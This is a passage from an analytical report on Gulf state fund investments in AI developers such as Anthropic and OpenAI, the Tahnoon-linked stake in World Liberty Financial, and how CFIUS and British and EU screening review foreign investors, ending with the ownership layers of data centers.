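Who approves a state fund's investment can depend on its size and political sensitivity, so the chairman's name does not reveal who made a particular decision. A committee of analysts might approve a $500 million purchase, while a $5 billion one in a politically sensitive company might go to the ruler's office. The terms are also private. An investor can sign a side letter, a separate agreement that gives it rights other shareholders lack, such as regular briefings or first refusal on the next round. When CFIUS asked several Gulf funds for access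 to their internal books, they balked at opening their full records to a foreign government, according to the people who described the dispute to Bloomberg in 2023. Their reluctance is understandable, since the United States would be unlikely to open its own accounts to Abu Dhabi, but it left American officials to judge the funds partly on trust.

### How Anthropic came to seek Gulf money

Anthropic refused to let Saudi Arabia buy the Anthropic shares held by the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but it let another Gulf state invest. FTX had bought about 8 percent of the company in 2021, and FTX's administrators sold the shares to repay customers. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had rejected Saudi Arabia on national security grounds. The American Bazaar later described the refusal as part of a period in which Anthropic avoided money from authoritarian governments.

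But the largest buyer in that sale was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. It agreed to pay about $500 million for what was then roughly 3 percent of Anthropic. Few readers of the court papers would have known from the name that the buyer belonged to the Abu Dhabi state. The shares carried no votes, so Anthropic gave up no control, and the money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Even so, Mubadala was a shareholder well over a year before Anthropic's supposed turn toward the Gulf.

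In 2025, Anthropic began to ask such funds for money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* recounts a July memo to staff, leaked to WIRED, in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". Amodei had earlier argued that democracies should decide how powerful AI enters the world. He now told staff, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." His reason was that rivals were already taking Gulf money, and a company that refused it might fall behind. He thought $100 billion or more was available in the region.

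Amodei's case depended on keeping the stakes purely financial, and he planned to refuse investors who asked for more. He also acknowledged the difficulty of running a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. QIA first invested about two months later, and MGX had also invested by February 2026. No Saudi fund appears on the Series H list, so Anthropic may still be excluding Saudi Arabia as a direct investor.

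Amodei's critics can fairly say that the company changed its position when it needed money. The episode is harder to use as evidence of foreign influence, because no Gulf fund had yet bought shares from Anthropic when he wrote the message, and Mubadala's earlier purchase gave it no votes. The prospect of investment changed the company's policy on whom to take money from, but nobody has shown that the investment later changed any other policy.

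### Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial

A different purchase linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, of a stake in World Liberty Financial, stayed out of public view for a year. President Trump's family founded the cryptocurrency company in 2024 with the family of Steve Witkoff, his envoy to the Middle East. World Liberty does not develop AI, but the purchase matters here because Tahnoon also chairs G42, which at the time wanted US permission to buy advanced AI chips.

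The *Wall Street Journal* reported on January 31, 2026 that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump took office in January 2025. The buyer was Aryam Investment 1, one of two companies of that name registered in Delaware and Abu Dhabi only weeks earlier. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family's at least $31 million. According to EnterpriseAM's *Tahnoon-linked entity quietly buys into Trump-linked US crypto venture*, the deal was to make Aryam the largest shareholder in World Liberty. Senate Banking Democrats report that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board afterward.

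World Liberty confirmed the investment. *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto company* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the company's spokesperson called any claim of a link to the administration's decisions on chips "100% false" and said it would be "un-American" to hold the company to a standard that no similar private company has to meet. The White House replied that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there are "no conflicts of interest". G42 did not immediately respond to Weiss. When Fortune asked Eric Trump in May 2025 whether G42 was an investor, he declined to say who the investors were.

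The dispute is now about the purpose of the purchase, not whether it happened. Senate Banking Democrats list ten US decisions since the deal that they say benefited the UAE. In May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia chips. In a letter to the US attorney in Delaware (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna raised the same sequence of events and argued that the Constitution's ban on gifts and payments from foreign states "may speak directly" to the facts.

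The order of events does not prove that the investment caused the decisions. The Commerce Department authorized chip exports to Saudi Arabia's Humain on the same day as to G42, although nobody has reported a Saudi stake in World Liberty. The US government also had its own reasons to favor both countries, which were offering to spend heavily on American technology. These facts weaken the claim that Abu Dhabi could only have obtained the chips by paying the Trump family. The payment may still have helped, for instance by making the agreement larger or faster, and only internal records or testimony could settle that.

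In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second deal, in which MGX would pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 percent a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to Bloomberg figures that the Senate staff cite. The foreign state fund could therefore benefit World Liberty's owners as a customer, without owning any shares in the company.

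The *Journal* reported in August 2026 that Tahnoon and other investors held 49 percent of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank, this time through an entity called StringZ Holding RSC, according to The Block's *UAE 'spy sheikh' takes 49% stake in Trump family's bank venture* (2026). The White House again denied any conflict of interest. That same month, World Liberty disclosed the names of two investment vehicles with owners in the UAE, along with 20 other people and entities, while defending a lawsuit by the crypto investor Justin Sun. Its lawyers used the disclosure to argue that the company's foreign members put the case outside the federal court's jurisdiction. The list gave no ownership percentages, according to WLFireside, a newsletter highly critical of the company.

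Senators Jack Reed and Andy Kim had also asked World Liberty to identify its beneficial owners (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Reed & Kim Demand Public Disclosure of World Liberty Financials' Beneficial Owners*). In October 2026, a shareholder of Circle, a rival stablecoin company, sued Trump and World Liberty over more than $2 billion in UAE-linked deals. World Liberty says it follows all US laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*).

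Tahnoon, the official whose funds appear in AI developers' press releases, also bought a politically sensitive stake in World Liberty through a new company with an unfamiliar name, and the American public learned of it from a newspaper. The case is evidence about disclosure, but poor evidence for what a small stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would bring. Tahnoon's side reportedly bought almost half of World Liberty and got board seats, and the suspected target of the influence was the US government, not the business.

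### Whether the government directs the fund

The argument that a state fund's stake gives its government harmful influence over an AI developer requires four claims to be true: the government directs the fund, the stake gives the fund some power over the developer, the government would use that power, and harm would follow. If, as an illustration, each claim were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the probability of all four being true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. The conclusion can therefore be unlikely even when each step is plausible, though a 24 percent chance of losing important secrets would still be worth preventing.

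There is strong evidence that governments can direct the Gulf funds. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in 2023 that US scrutiny of Abu Dhabi was particularly acute because the same few royals made decisions on national security, foreign policy and international investment. Tahnoon's posts support this account. If he wanted something from an American developer as security adviser, he could invest in it as head of a fund without another official's approval.

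Defenders of the funds can cite the Santiago Principles, a voluntary code that a group of state funds agreed on in 2008. Funds that follow it invest on economic and financial grounds and publish any other considerations that guide them. Nobody enforces the code, however, and a fund would be unlikely to disclose its own breach. Funds from Qatar, Singapore and the UAE helped write the code, while Saudi Arabia took part only as an observer.

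Research suggests that politicians influence what a government investment fund buys. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) found that funds with politicians in their governance were much more likely to invest at home, and did worse by one measure of timing, than funds that relied on outside managers. The study covers investments made before 2008 and does not address whether governments use foreign stakes to obtain secrets or favors.

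A former prime minister of Singapore has chaired GIC, and the state owns Temasek outright, yet American officials have shown little public concern about either fund. This may reflect Singapore's good relations with Washington more than any difference in the funds' independence.

### What power a small stake brings

A stake of about 2 percent brings very few votes. At Anthropic, where business partners such as Amazon hold close to 30 percent of the shares without votes, a fund that owned 2 percent of the company in voting shares would have roughly 2.9 percent of the voting class. That class has 49.9 percent of the general vote, so the fund would have

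0.029 × 49.9 = about 1.4 percent.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes. The state funds could not outvote them even by all voting together. None of Anthropic's funding round announcements mentions a board seat for a state fund.

Access to information is a more realistic benefit, though going public has reduced it. Investors in private companies often negotiate for financial reports and meetings with managers. Once a company lists its shares in the United States, Regulation FD generally stops it from giving important information to favored shareholders without publishing it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A fund that was briefed on research before the listing would still have that knowledge. OpenAI remains private, so its investors' information rights depend on contracts that outsiders cannot read.

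MGX could learn more than most investors because it has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. An investor that received confidential forecasts from all three could compare their progress and spending, which none of the three companies could do. Private investment firms such as Coatue have also backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so this problem is not limited to governments. MGX also has no evident reason to damage one of its investments to benefit another.

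The strongest argument that these funds have influence is that developers hope for more money from them, which Amodei conceded gives investors soft power. That power is much weaker at Anthropic now than when he wrote. By the time it filed its prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and its listing also allowed it to raise money from public investors. OpenAI was still trying to complete a funding round on December 1, so it has more reason to keep MGX content. The same stake can therefore give a fund little influence at one developer and a fair amount at another, and that influence can change within a year.

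A Gulf government may have more influence over an AI developer through the land, electricity and government contracts it can offer than through its shares. If Abu Dhabi wanted a favor from OpenAI, its role in building data centers would probably help it more than a stake of around 1 percent.

### Whether a government would use it

Some evidence suggests that governments use state investments for political ends. The *Financial Times* reported that during a diplomatic dispute in 2018, Saudi Arabia's central bank and state pension funds told their managers to sell Canadian assets. This was open punishment of a country rather than private pressure on a company, but it shows that a government may put politics before returns.

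Studies of listed companies give mixed results. *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) found that share prices usually rose when a state fund invested, and that more than half of the companies later showed signs that the fund was monitoring or influencing them. Ordinary large shareholders also monitor and influence companies, often to the company's benefit. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that prices rose less when a state fund invested than when a comparable private investor did. The gap was larger when the fund took a board seat, or when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. The paper concluded that political influence lowers a company's value.

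That pattern suggests looking at board seats and stake size before the investor's nationality. It also makes the known stakes in AI developers look fairly safe, since they are small and none has come with a publicly reported board seat. However, both studies concern listed companies, and most state investments in AI developers took place on private terms, before the developers went public.

Gulf officials argue that they have strong reasons to behave well. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in 2023 that his country was working "closely and positively" with the United States, including CFIUS, to protect sensitive technology. Gulf funds do have some financial incentive to cooperate. Of the $89 billion they invested in 2022, $52 billion went to Europe and North America, according to the data firm Global SWF. A fund caught stealing an American developer's secrets could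 lose access to its most important market. But that risk deters only conduct that someone might detect. It would not stop a senior official from calling a chief executive to ask for early access to a model, and the chief executive might agree without recording why.

### What harm could follow

American concern about the Gulf funds has been more about China than about the Gulf. By late 2023, Biden administration officials feared that critical technology, infrastructure and data could reach Beijing through the UAE. CFIUS was reviewing several multibillion-dollar deals, and cabinet officials were looking at more than half a dozen acquisitions by investors including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Mubadala and PIF. Gulf funds' acquisitions and investments in China rose from about $100 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023. Mubadala was expanding its operations there, and G42 had hired a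 former executive of the Chinese retailer JD.com to run a $10 billion technology fund.

Those figures show commercial ties, which many American investment firms also had. The $2.3 billion was also small compared with the US deals the Gulf funds took part in that year, which were worth more than $23 billion. Gulf officials said they were not trying to replace the United States as their main investment partner.

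The more serious accusation is that G42 itself supplied American technology that helped China improve its missiles. US intelligence officials believed this, according to a *Financial Times* article that the Senate staff cite, but their evidence is not public. G42 promised to give up its Chinese holdings to gain access to American technology, but a new Abu Dhabi investment firm, Lunate, took over its China fund. Senate Banking Democrats present this as an attempt to obscure the ties. The Trump administration has since treated G42 and MGX as acceptable partners. In January 2026, MGX received 15 percent of TikTok's US business in the sale that Washington had forced on ByteDance. Supporters of the UAE can cite that sale as proof of trust, while the Senate staff count it among the favors the UAE received.

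Even if the missile accusation is true, G42 did not get the technology by owning shares in an AI developer. To cause similar harm through a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI, a fund would have to obtain technical secrets from the developer, pass them to its own government or another company, and let them reach China. A passive investor would fail at the first step, because the financial reports it receives do not contain model weights. There is no public evidence that a state fund has obtained such secrets from a frontier developer. The risk would be much higher if a fund had negotiated visits or technical briefings, so the missing side letters matter more than the missing dollar amounts.

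More subtly, a developer might bend its policies to please a shareholder. It might sell a government a surveillance tool it would otherwise have refused to sell, or stop criticizing that government's treatment of dissidents. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the developer was trying to please the shareholder or just to win customers in the Gulf, a motive it would still have if the shareholder were removed.

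One consequence requires no influence at all. From Series F to Series H, the value of Anthropic's existing shares rose by a factor of about

(350 ÷ 183) × (900 ÷ 380) = 4.5,

where 350 and 900 are the company's valuations in billions of dollars just before the new money came in. Other new shares, such as those for employees, would reduce the gain somewhat. If QIA put $1 billion into the September 2025 round, that investment was worth up to $4.5 billion by the following May. Amodei had told his staff to expect that Gulf rulers would profit from the company's success, and on paper they already have.

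## How governments review foreign investors

CFIUS can demand the private contracts between a state fund and an AI developer, question the investor and penalize false answers, but only for deals that it knows about and that fall within its authority.

### Who has to notify CFIUS

Investors must notify CFIUS in two situations. The first is when a foreign government acquires a "substantial interest" in a US business that works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Under the regulations, this generally means that the investor buys at least 25 percent of the voting rights and a foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the investor. The second is when an investor gains control of, or makes a covered investment in, a company whose critical technology would require an export license to share with that investor.

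A state fund that bought 2 percent of a frontier developer would be far below the 25 percent threshold. It might still have to file because of the developer's technology. But CFIUS takes its definition of critical technology from export control lists, and even one of the world's most capable models can be absent from them.

CFIUS may excuse a state-owned investor from the first requirement if the investor shows that its government does not direct its investments and that it has cooperated with CFIUS before. CFIUS excused no investors in 2025, according to its annual report for that year, published in August 2026.

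All other investors can choose whether to file. Many do so to gain a safe harbor, which means that neither CFIUS nor the president will reopen a cleared deal unless the parties misled officials or broke a condition. An investor who does not file saves months of work but can still be ordered to sell years later. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, a US maker of audiovisual equipment, in 2020, and President Trump ordered it to sell five years later. Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued to enforce the order, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), a law firm's reading of the annual report.

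### What a filing reveals about owners

An investor can submit either a declaration, typically no more than five pages long, or a full notice. A notice must include a chart of the companies above the buyer, up to its ultimate parent, and describe any foreign government's rights in them. It must also give personal details of the directors and officers and of every individual who owns 5 percent or more of the buyer or its ultimate parent.

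These requirements reveal much more than a share register does. They can still miss someone who holds shares through a nominee, or someone who owns 4 percent of the buyer, unless officials ask about smaller holders. The parties must certify that their answers are accurate, and if they lie, they can lose the safe harbor and be fined. In 2024, CFIUS imposed a penalty for material misstatements in one notice, according to Kirkland & Ellis. The committee does not publish how often it discovers an owner whom the parties left out, so there is no public measure of how well its questions detect deliberate concealment.

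### The stages of a case

The law sets a time limit for each stage. Government shutdowns paused these limits in some cases for more than 120 days, which the figures for 2025 leave out.

| Stage | Time limit | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | 30.1 days |
| Comments on a draft notice | 10 business days | 5.35 business days |
| Acceptance of the final notice | 10 business days | 3.44 business days |
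| Review | 45 days | 45.4 days for cases that ended here |
| Investigation | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 82.8 days, including the review, for cases that ended here |
| President's decision | 15 days | Not published |

Once CFIUS accepts a notice, the longest route through the official stages is therefore

45 + 45 + 15 + 15 = 120 days.

Many cases take longer because the parties withdraw the notice near the deadline and file it again, which restarts the review. They did this with 51 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, usually to gain time to negotiate conditions. A notice generally adds three and a half to five months to a deal, according to *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), a guide for clients from the law firm Dechert. Other practitioners allow five or six months, according to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington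 think tank.

A declaration is quicker than a full notice if CFIUS clears the deal, as it did for 92 of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025. In 36 cases it asked for a full notice, so the parties had to start again after a month. In another 11 it reached no conclusion, which leaves the parties free to close the deal but without a safe harbor.

### What CFIUS can decide

CFIUS has approved more than 90 percent of deals over five years. In 2025 it cleared 67 percent in the first stage, which is either a 30-day assessment or a 45-day review. It investigated 114 of the 207 notices that year. It cleared 15 notices after the parties accepted binding conditions in a mitigation agreement. Parties abandoned ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS saw no way to remove the risk or because the parties would not accept its terms. Presidents have blocked 11 transactions since 1990, by the Congressional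 Research Service's count, and the government never enforced two of those orders.

Mitigation agreements can separate owning a company from running it. Conditions that CFIUS used in 2025 include:

- limits on sharing trade secrets and technical information with the investor
- separate computer networks
- a director or security officer whom the government has approved
- government approval before the investor increases its stake or rights
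- a proxy agreement or voting trust, under which someone acceptable to the committee casts the investor's votes

For an AI developer, barring the investor's staff from accessing model weights would address the risk more directly than reducing the investor's stake. Companies may have little time to negotiate such terms because CFIUS can now demand a substantive response to a proposal within three business days, according to Dechert.

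A condition is useful only if someone checks that the company obeys it. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements or conditions, down from 79 visits in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis attributes the drop to the shutdowns rather than a change of policy. That is plausible, but fewer visits would have helped an investor who wanted to break the rules, whatever the cause.

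### How often Gulf investors file

Investors from the United Arab Emirates file far more often than those from the other Gulf states. The table shows the number of filings for each investor home country, with China for comparison.

| Home country | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Notices, 2023–2025 | Declarations, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 61 | 15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
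| Qatar | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| China | 33 | 5 | 92 | 9 |

These figures count filings, so a deal that the parties withdrew and refiled appears more than once. If each deal is counted once, investors from Japan, the UAE and Canada filed the most notices in 2025, and China drops out of the top three. Kirkland & Ellis calculates that at least 18 of the 33 Chinese notices were probably repeats, a sign that Chinese buyers struggle to get approval.

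In 2025, eight of the UAE's filings and one each from Saudi Arabia and Qatar concerned companies with critical technology. CFIUS does not name the companies, so the public cannot tell from these figures whether MGX, for example, ever filed over its stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

### Deals that nobody reported

A separate Treasury office looks for deals that should perhaps have come to CFIUS but did not. Its leads come from other agencies, public tips, classified intelligence, news reports, commercial databases and members of Congress, and sometimes from investors who report themselves. In 2025 the search narrowed as follows:

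- CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases.
- It examined 90 of them more closely.
- It opened official inquiries into 62, which means that it contacted the parties and asked questions.
- It requested a filing in nine. In two other cases the parties filed before it asked.

Most of the thousands may well have been harmless or outside the committee's authority. Officials may also have set some aside because they saw no visible foreign connection. A database entry showing that a Delaware fund bought 2 percent of an AI start-up gives an analyst no reason to pick it out. News reports and tips have the same weakness, because someone has to know or suspect who the real buyer is.

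CFIUS opened 84 inquiries in 2022, 60 in 2023 and 76 in 2024, and requested between 11 and 13 filings in each of those years. Hiring more staff and buying new data has not yet increased the number of cases, though it may have improved their quality.

### Wright USA, Rain and MineOne

In 2015, the Chinese conglomerate Fosun acquired Wright USA, an insurer that sold liability cover to CIA and FBI officers. According to Swift and Soh, the insurer's records included names, job titles and personal details of tens of thousands of people in US intelligence, some of them undercover. They write that officials had vetted the underwriters who handled applications but had not checked who owned the company. CFIUS examined the purchase only after it closed, and American owners soon took the insurer back.

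Swift and Soh, who want stricter rules, blame "an opaque web of shell companies", but they also report that officials did not investigate the owners. Fosun was a well-known group listed in Hong Kong, so the officials' failure to check was at least part of the problem. Swift and Soh offer no evidence that Fosun copied the records or gave them to the Chinese state. The case shows the weakness of a late review, because officials could force a sale but could not take back any information the former owner had already seen.

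Rain, a California start-up that designed AI chips, had a publicly known Saudi investor. Prosperity7, a venture fund of the state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for it in 2022. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also backed Rain. Martin (2026) recalls in *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* that the Saudi fund had to give up its stake in 2023. News reports at the time attributed the sale to CFIUS.

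The committee has never explained its reasons, but the Rain case is evidence that the United States will undo a small investment by a friendly government's fund if the target's technology is sensitive enough. Gulf funds have since bought much more valuable stakes in frontier developers, with no public sign of a forced sale. That may be because their rights in those companies are weaker than Prosperity7's were at Rain, or because the US government's view of Gulf money has changed, but the public record does not show which.

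MineOne, a British Virgin Islands company owned mostly by Chinese nationals, bought land in 2022 within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which operates nuclear missiles. The company installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency and did not notify CFIUS, which learned of the site from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove the equipment and sell the land. In the order, he cited how close the site was to the base and the possibility that the foreign-made equipment could help someone spy on it, but he did not accuse MineOne of spying.

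A cryptocurrency mine is a simple kind of data center, so this case is the closest of the three to an AI data center. Offshore registration did not protect the buyer once officials looked into the purchase, but they looked because someone noticed the site and it was near a missile base. A stake of the same value in a fund would have had no site for neighbors to notice and report.

### The America First Investment Policy

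In a memorandum of February 21, 2025, the America First Investment Policy, President Trump set out to make investment in the United States easier for allies and harder for a list of "foreign adversaries" that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The memorandum called for a fast track for investors "from specified allied and partner sources" who avoid partnering with adversaries (quoted in Li, Alvarez and colleagues, *US Treasury announces fast track pilot program for foreign investment reviews*). It also promised to restrict adversaries' investment in strategic industries and to end open-ended mitigation agreements.

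The memorandum did not change the law, so CFIUS still judges each deal on its own facts. Policy toward China is also not entirely settled. The administration has discussed a "Board of Investment" with Beijing, a forum for investment questions that so far has no defined powers. Dechert cautions that the board does not exempt anyone from review.

### The Known Investor Program

The US Treasury Department is building the fast track, called the Known Investor Program, which would have frequent investors answer a long questionnaire before they have a deal to submit. The draft terms are in the department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

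To be eligible, an investor would need to have submitted at least three deals in the past three years and to expect another within twelve months. The draft would exclude an investor if any of the following were true:

- An adversary government, or a party on certain US restricted lists, holds more than 10 percent of it or can appoint a director.
- A company based in an adversary country, or a citizen of one, holds more than 25 percent of it.
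- Any of its directors or officers is a citizen of an adversary country or is mainly based in one.
- It knowingly uses equipment from companies on certain of those lists.
- In the past five years, CFIUS notified it of a material misstatement or a serious breach of conditions.

As drafted, the 25 percent test applies to any single holder and does not mention adding holders' stakes together. Two unrelated Chinese companies could apparently each own 20 percent of a fund without disqualifying it. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would have added together the stakes of listed owners. The equipment test could be surprisingly strict. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei is on one of the lists, so a fund that uses Huawei network equipment in its offices could fail the test even if its ownership raises no concerns.

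An eligible investor would then have to identify everyone with more than 5 percent of its votes or profits, directly or indirectly. It would also list the funds it has used for US investments in the past five years and provide information on its limited partners and frequent co-investors. The Treasury also wants to know about influence in practice, specifically which vetoes the investor normally negotiates, how often it has used them, and how its board representatives pass on what they learn.

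The tests for entry mostly concern who owns and runs the investor, not where it invests. A Gulf fund with large holdings in China could therefore pass, but it would have to describe those holdings in the questionnaire, and officials could count them against it.

The program would speed up only part of a review. CFIUS weighs the threat that an investor poses, the vulnerability of the US business and the consequences if the two combine. Answers given in advance help the committee assess the threat, but it cannot study the business until it knows which one the investor wants to buy. Joining would not guarantee approval or shorten the legal time limits. CSIS reports that some investors with a good record with the committee doubt that the benefit would justify the paperwork.

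The program is still a pilot. The Treasury announced it in May 2025, tested the questionnaire on a small group of frequent filers whose names it keeps secret, and took public comments until March 18, 2026. In September an official said the government expected to introduce the program in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

### Delay and concealment

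Gulf funds want the fast-track program because they find CFIUS slow and its decisions hard to understand. Yasir Al Rumayyan, who runs Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, said in 2025 that the fund could invest much more in the United States without the restrictions, Martin reports. Officials discussed admitting the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar to the program, according to anonymous sources in a story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

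The complaint is hard to test because CFIUS does not publish how long cases take by country. Gulf investors may wait longer than Japanese ones, or they may just dislike a wait that everyone shares. Three and a half months matters more in an AI funding round than in the purchase of a port, because the price can double in that time and other investors are ready to sign. To avoid the delay, an investor might drop the rights that give CFIUS authority over the deal, which would be good for security, or might close without filing and hope that CFIUS does not review it.

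Swift and Soh argue that hidden ownership is a bigger problem than delay. They welcome the program's demand for ownership information but say it reaches "only willing participants", not investors who hide behind American shell companies. They point out that people form more than two million companies in the United States each year, far too many for CFIUS to check. They want the government to fully enforce the Corporate Transparency Act so that officials could look up the owners.

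The fast-track program cannot find hidden owners, but that is a reason to add to it rather than drop it. A frequent filer such as a Gulf state fund is already visible, and the remaining questions are about its rights and its ties to China, which the questionnaire covers thoroughly. The stronger argument for the program is that it might free staff to look for hidden owners. CFIUS examined 90 unreported deals in 2025, out of thousands. Gulf funds and their critics could both gain if the Treasury used the saved hours for that search, but the draft does not commit it to do so.

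### The greenfield gap

CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of an existing American business. It generally cannot review a greenfield investment, in which the investor sets up a new company and builds its own premises, because the investor acquires no existing US business. The main exception is real estate near certain military bases, ports and other sensitive sites.

This matters for AI because so many data centers are new. A Chinese company that tried to buy an American data center operator would face a review, but it might not face one if it leased an empty field far from any listed base and built there. Either way, it could control the same number of chips. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, said in June that AI was "top of mind" for the committee and that data centers were part of the concern, according to MLex (2026). Kirkland & Ellis expects the committee to presume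 that foreign investment in US data centers is sensitive. But this concern does not by itself give the committee authority over new construction.

The exception for real estate also has gaps. In 2022 the Treasury decided that CFIUS could not review a Chinese company's purchase of land near an Air Force base in North Dakota, because the rules at the time did not cover that location. The Treasury has since added bases to the list of covered sites, which helps at those locations.

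The America First Investment Policy promised to work with Congress to strengthen the committee's authority over greenfield investments. As of August 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills that would widen the committee's jurisdiction over farmland or ban some investments by China and other adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service. Swift and Soh suggest extending its authority more narrowly, to new projects that are near sensitive government sites, are in industries where a filing is already mandatory, or have investors connected to adversary countries or to countries whose governments steer the economy.

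A broad extension would work against the president's other aim. Foreign governments and companies have pledged more than $5 trillion of investment in the United States, by the White House's count, and much of that would presumably go into new factories and data centers. Sending each one through CFIUS would lengthen the delays that the Known Investor Program is meant to cut. Defenders of the present rule can also argue that a new business has no secrets or customers to take over. That argument is fair for a tire factory but weaker for a data center, where the danger lies in what the owner could do with the machines once they are running.

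Of the three triggers, location would be the hardest to evade. Officials can see a building even if they cannot see who owns it, whereas a rule for investors connected to adversaries works only when somebody discovers the connection. But a location trigger would do little about a remote data center that rents its chips to customers abroad. A trigger based on the facility's size or purpose would be more useful for that risk.

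### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, any buyer, British or foreign, must notify the government when acquiring more than 25 percent of the shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive fields, including AI and data infrastructure. If the buyer completes the deal without approval, the purchase is legally void.

Britain's filing rule applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, which helps officials find hidden owners. A Chinese investor who used a British shell company to buy 30 percent of an AI developer would still have to file, and officials could then ask who was behind the shell. In the United States, the same investor could present a shell company as a domestic buyer with nothing to report. The British rule also brings in many harmless domestic deals, and it misses small stakes, since a fund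 that buys 2 percent has no duty to file. The government can call in a smaller purchase for review up to five years after the deal if it gives the buyer material influence over the company, but like CFIUS it has to learn of the deal first. It can also review purchases of land and other assets, which lets it examine some new sites.

The original AI category covered only work on AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, and for cybersecurity. A general-purpose model can be used for all of these, so a frontier developer would have been unwise to assume it was exempt.

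In the European Union, national governments decide whether to block a deal. A 2019 EU regulation let them share information and gave the European Commission a right to comment, but did not require any country to have a screening system. In December 2025, negotiators agreed on a revision that requires every member state to screen foreign investments in a common list of fields, including AI and semiconductors.

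The revision also extends screening to EU companies that foreign investors control, so an investor can no longer avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Luxembourg. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary could not use its screening law to stop a Hungarian company from buying a gravel quarry business on the ground that the buyer's ultimate parent was in Bermuda. Other EU companies stood between the buyer and that parent, and the court held that blocking the purchase breached the freedom to set up business within the EU. Under the revised rules, officials still have to trace the chain of owners above the buyer. The 2019 regulation already required governments to identify the "ultimate investor" when they share information on a deal, but they can share only the name they have found.

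## Who owns and who controls a data center

A reviewer who has traced a buyer's owners still has to work out what the buyer would control. That is harder for a data center than for most businesses, because one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may operate them.

### The layers of a data center

Seven parties can own or control some part of the same data center: the owner of the land, the owner of the building, the power supplier, the owner of the chips, the operator, the tenant and the lender. One company may fill several of these roles. Developers often split the roles because investors want different things. Pension funds like buildings that earn rent for decades, while chips can become outdated within a few years.

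In November 2026, a Blackstone property trust agreed to buy 75 percent of 13 Amazon data center buildings for $5 billion and lease them back to Amazon, according to *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026). The Irish Times' *Blackstone Reit to buy Amazon data centres in $5bn deal* (2026) describes the buildings as "powered shells". A powered shell has walls, a roof and an electricity supply, but the tenant installs the computing equipment. A foreign investor in the trust would therefore own a share of the buildings but not of Amazon's equipment inside them.

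"Operator" can mean either of two jobs. A building operator keeps the power and cooling running. A computing operator, often a cloud company, runs the machines and decides which customers may use them.

| Party | What it can normally see | What it can stop | What it can divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Construction and traffic at the site | Uses that the ground lease forbids | The site, once the lease ends |
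| Building owner | Rent, power use, who enters | Renewal of the lease, or access after a default | The space, once the lease ends |
| Power supplier | Electricity use over time | The power, within the contract and the law | Power that the contract does not reserve |
| Chip owner | Where the chips are, and little else if someone else runs them | Use of the chips after a default | The chips, once their lease ends |
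| Computing operator | Customers, how much they use and possibly their data | A customer's service | Computing power, to another customer |
| Tenant | Everything its own machines do | Its own work | Computing power, if it rents its machines out |
| Lender | Accounts and progress reports | New debt or a sale, if the loan says so | The whole asset, by seizing and selling it after a default |

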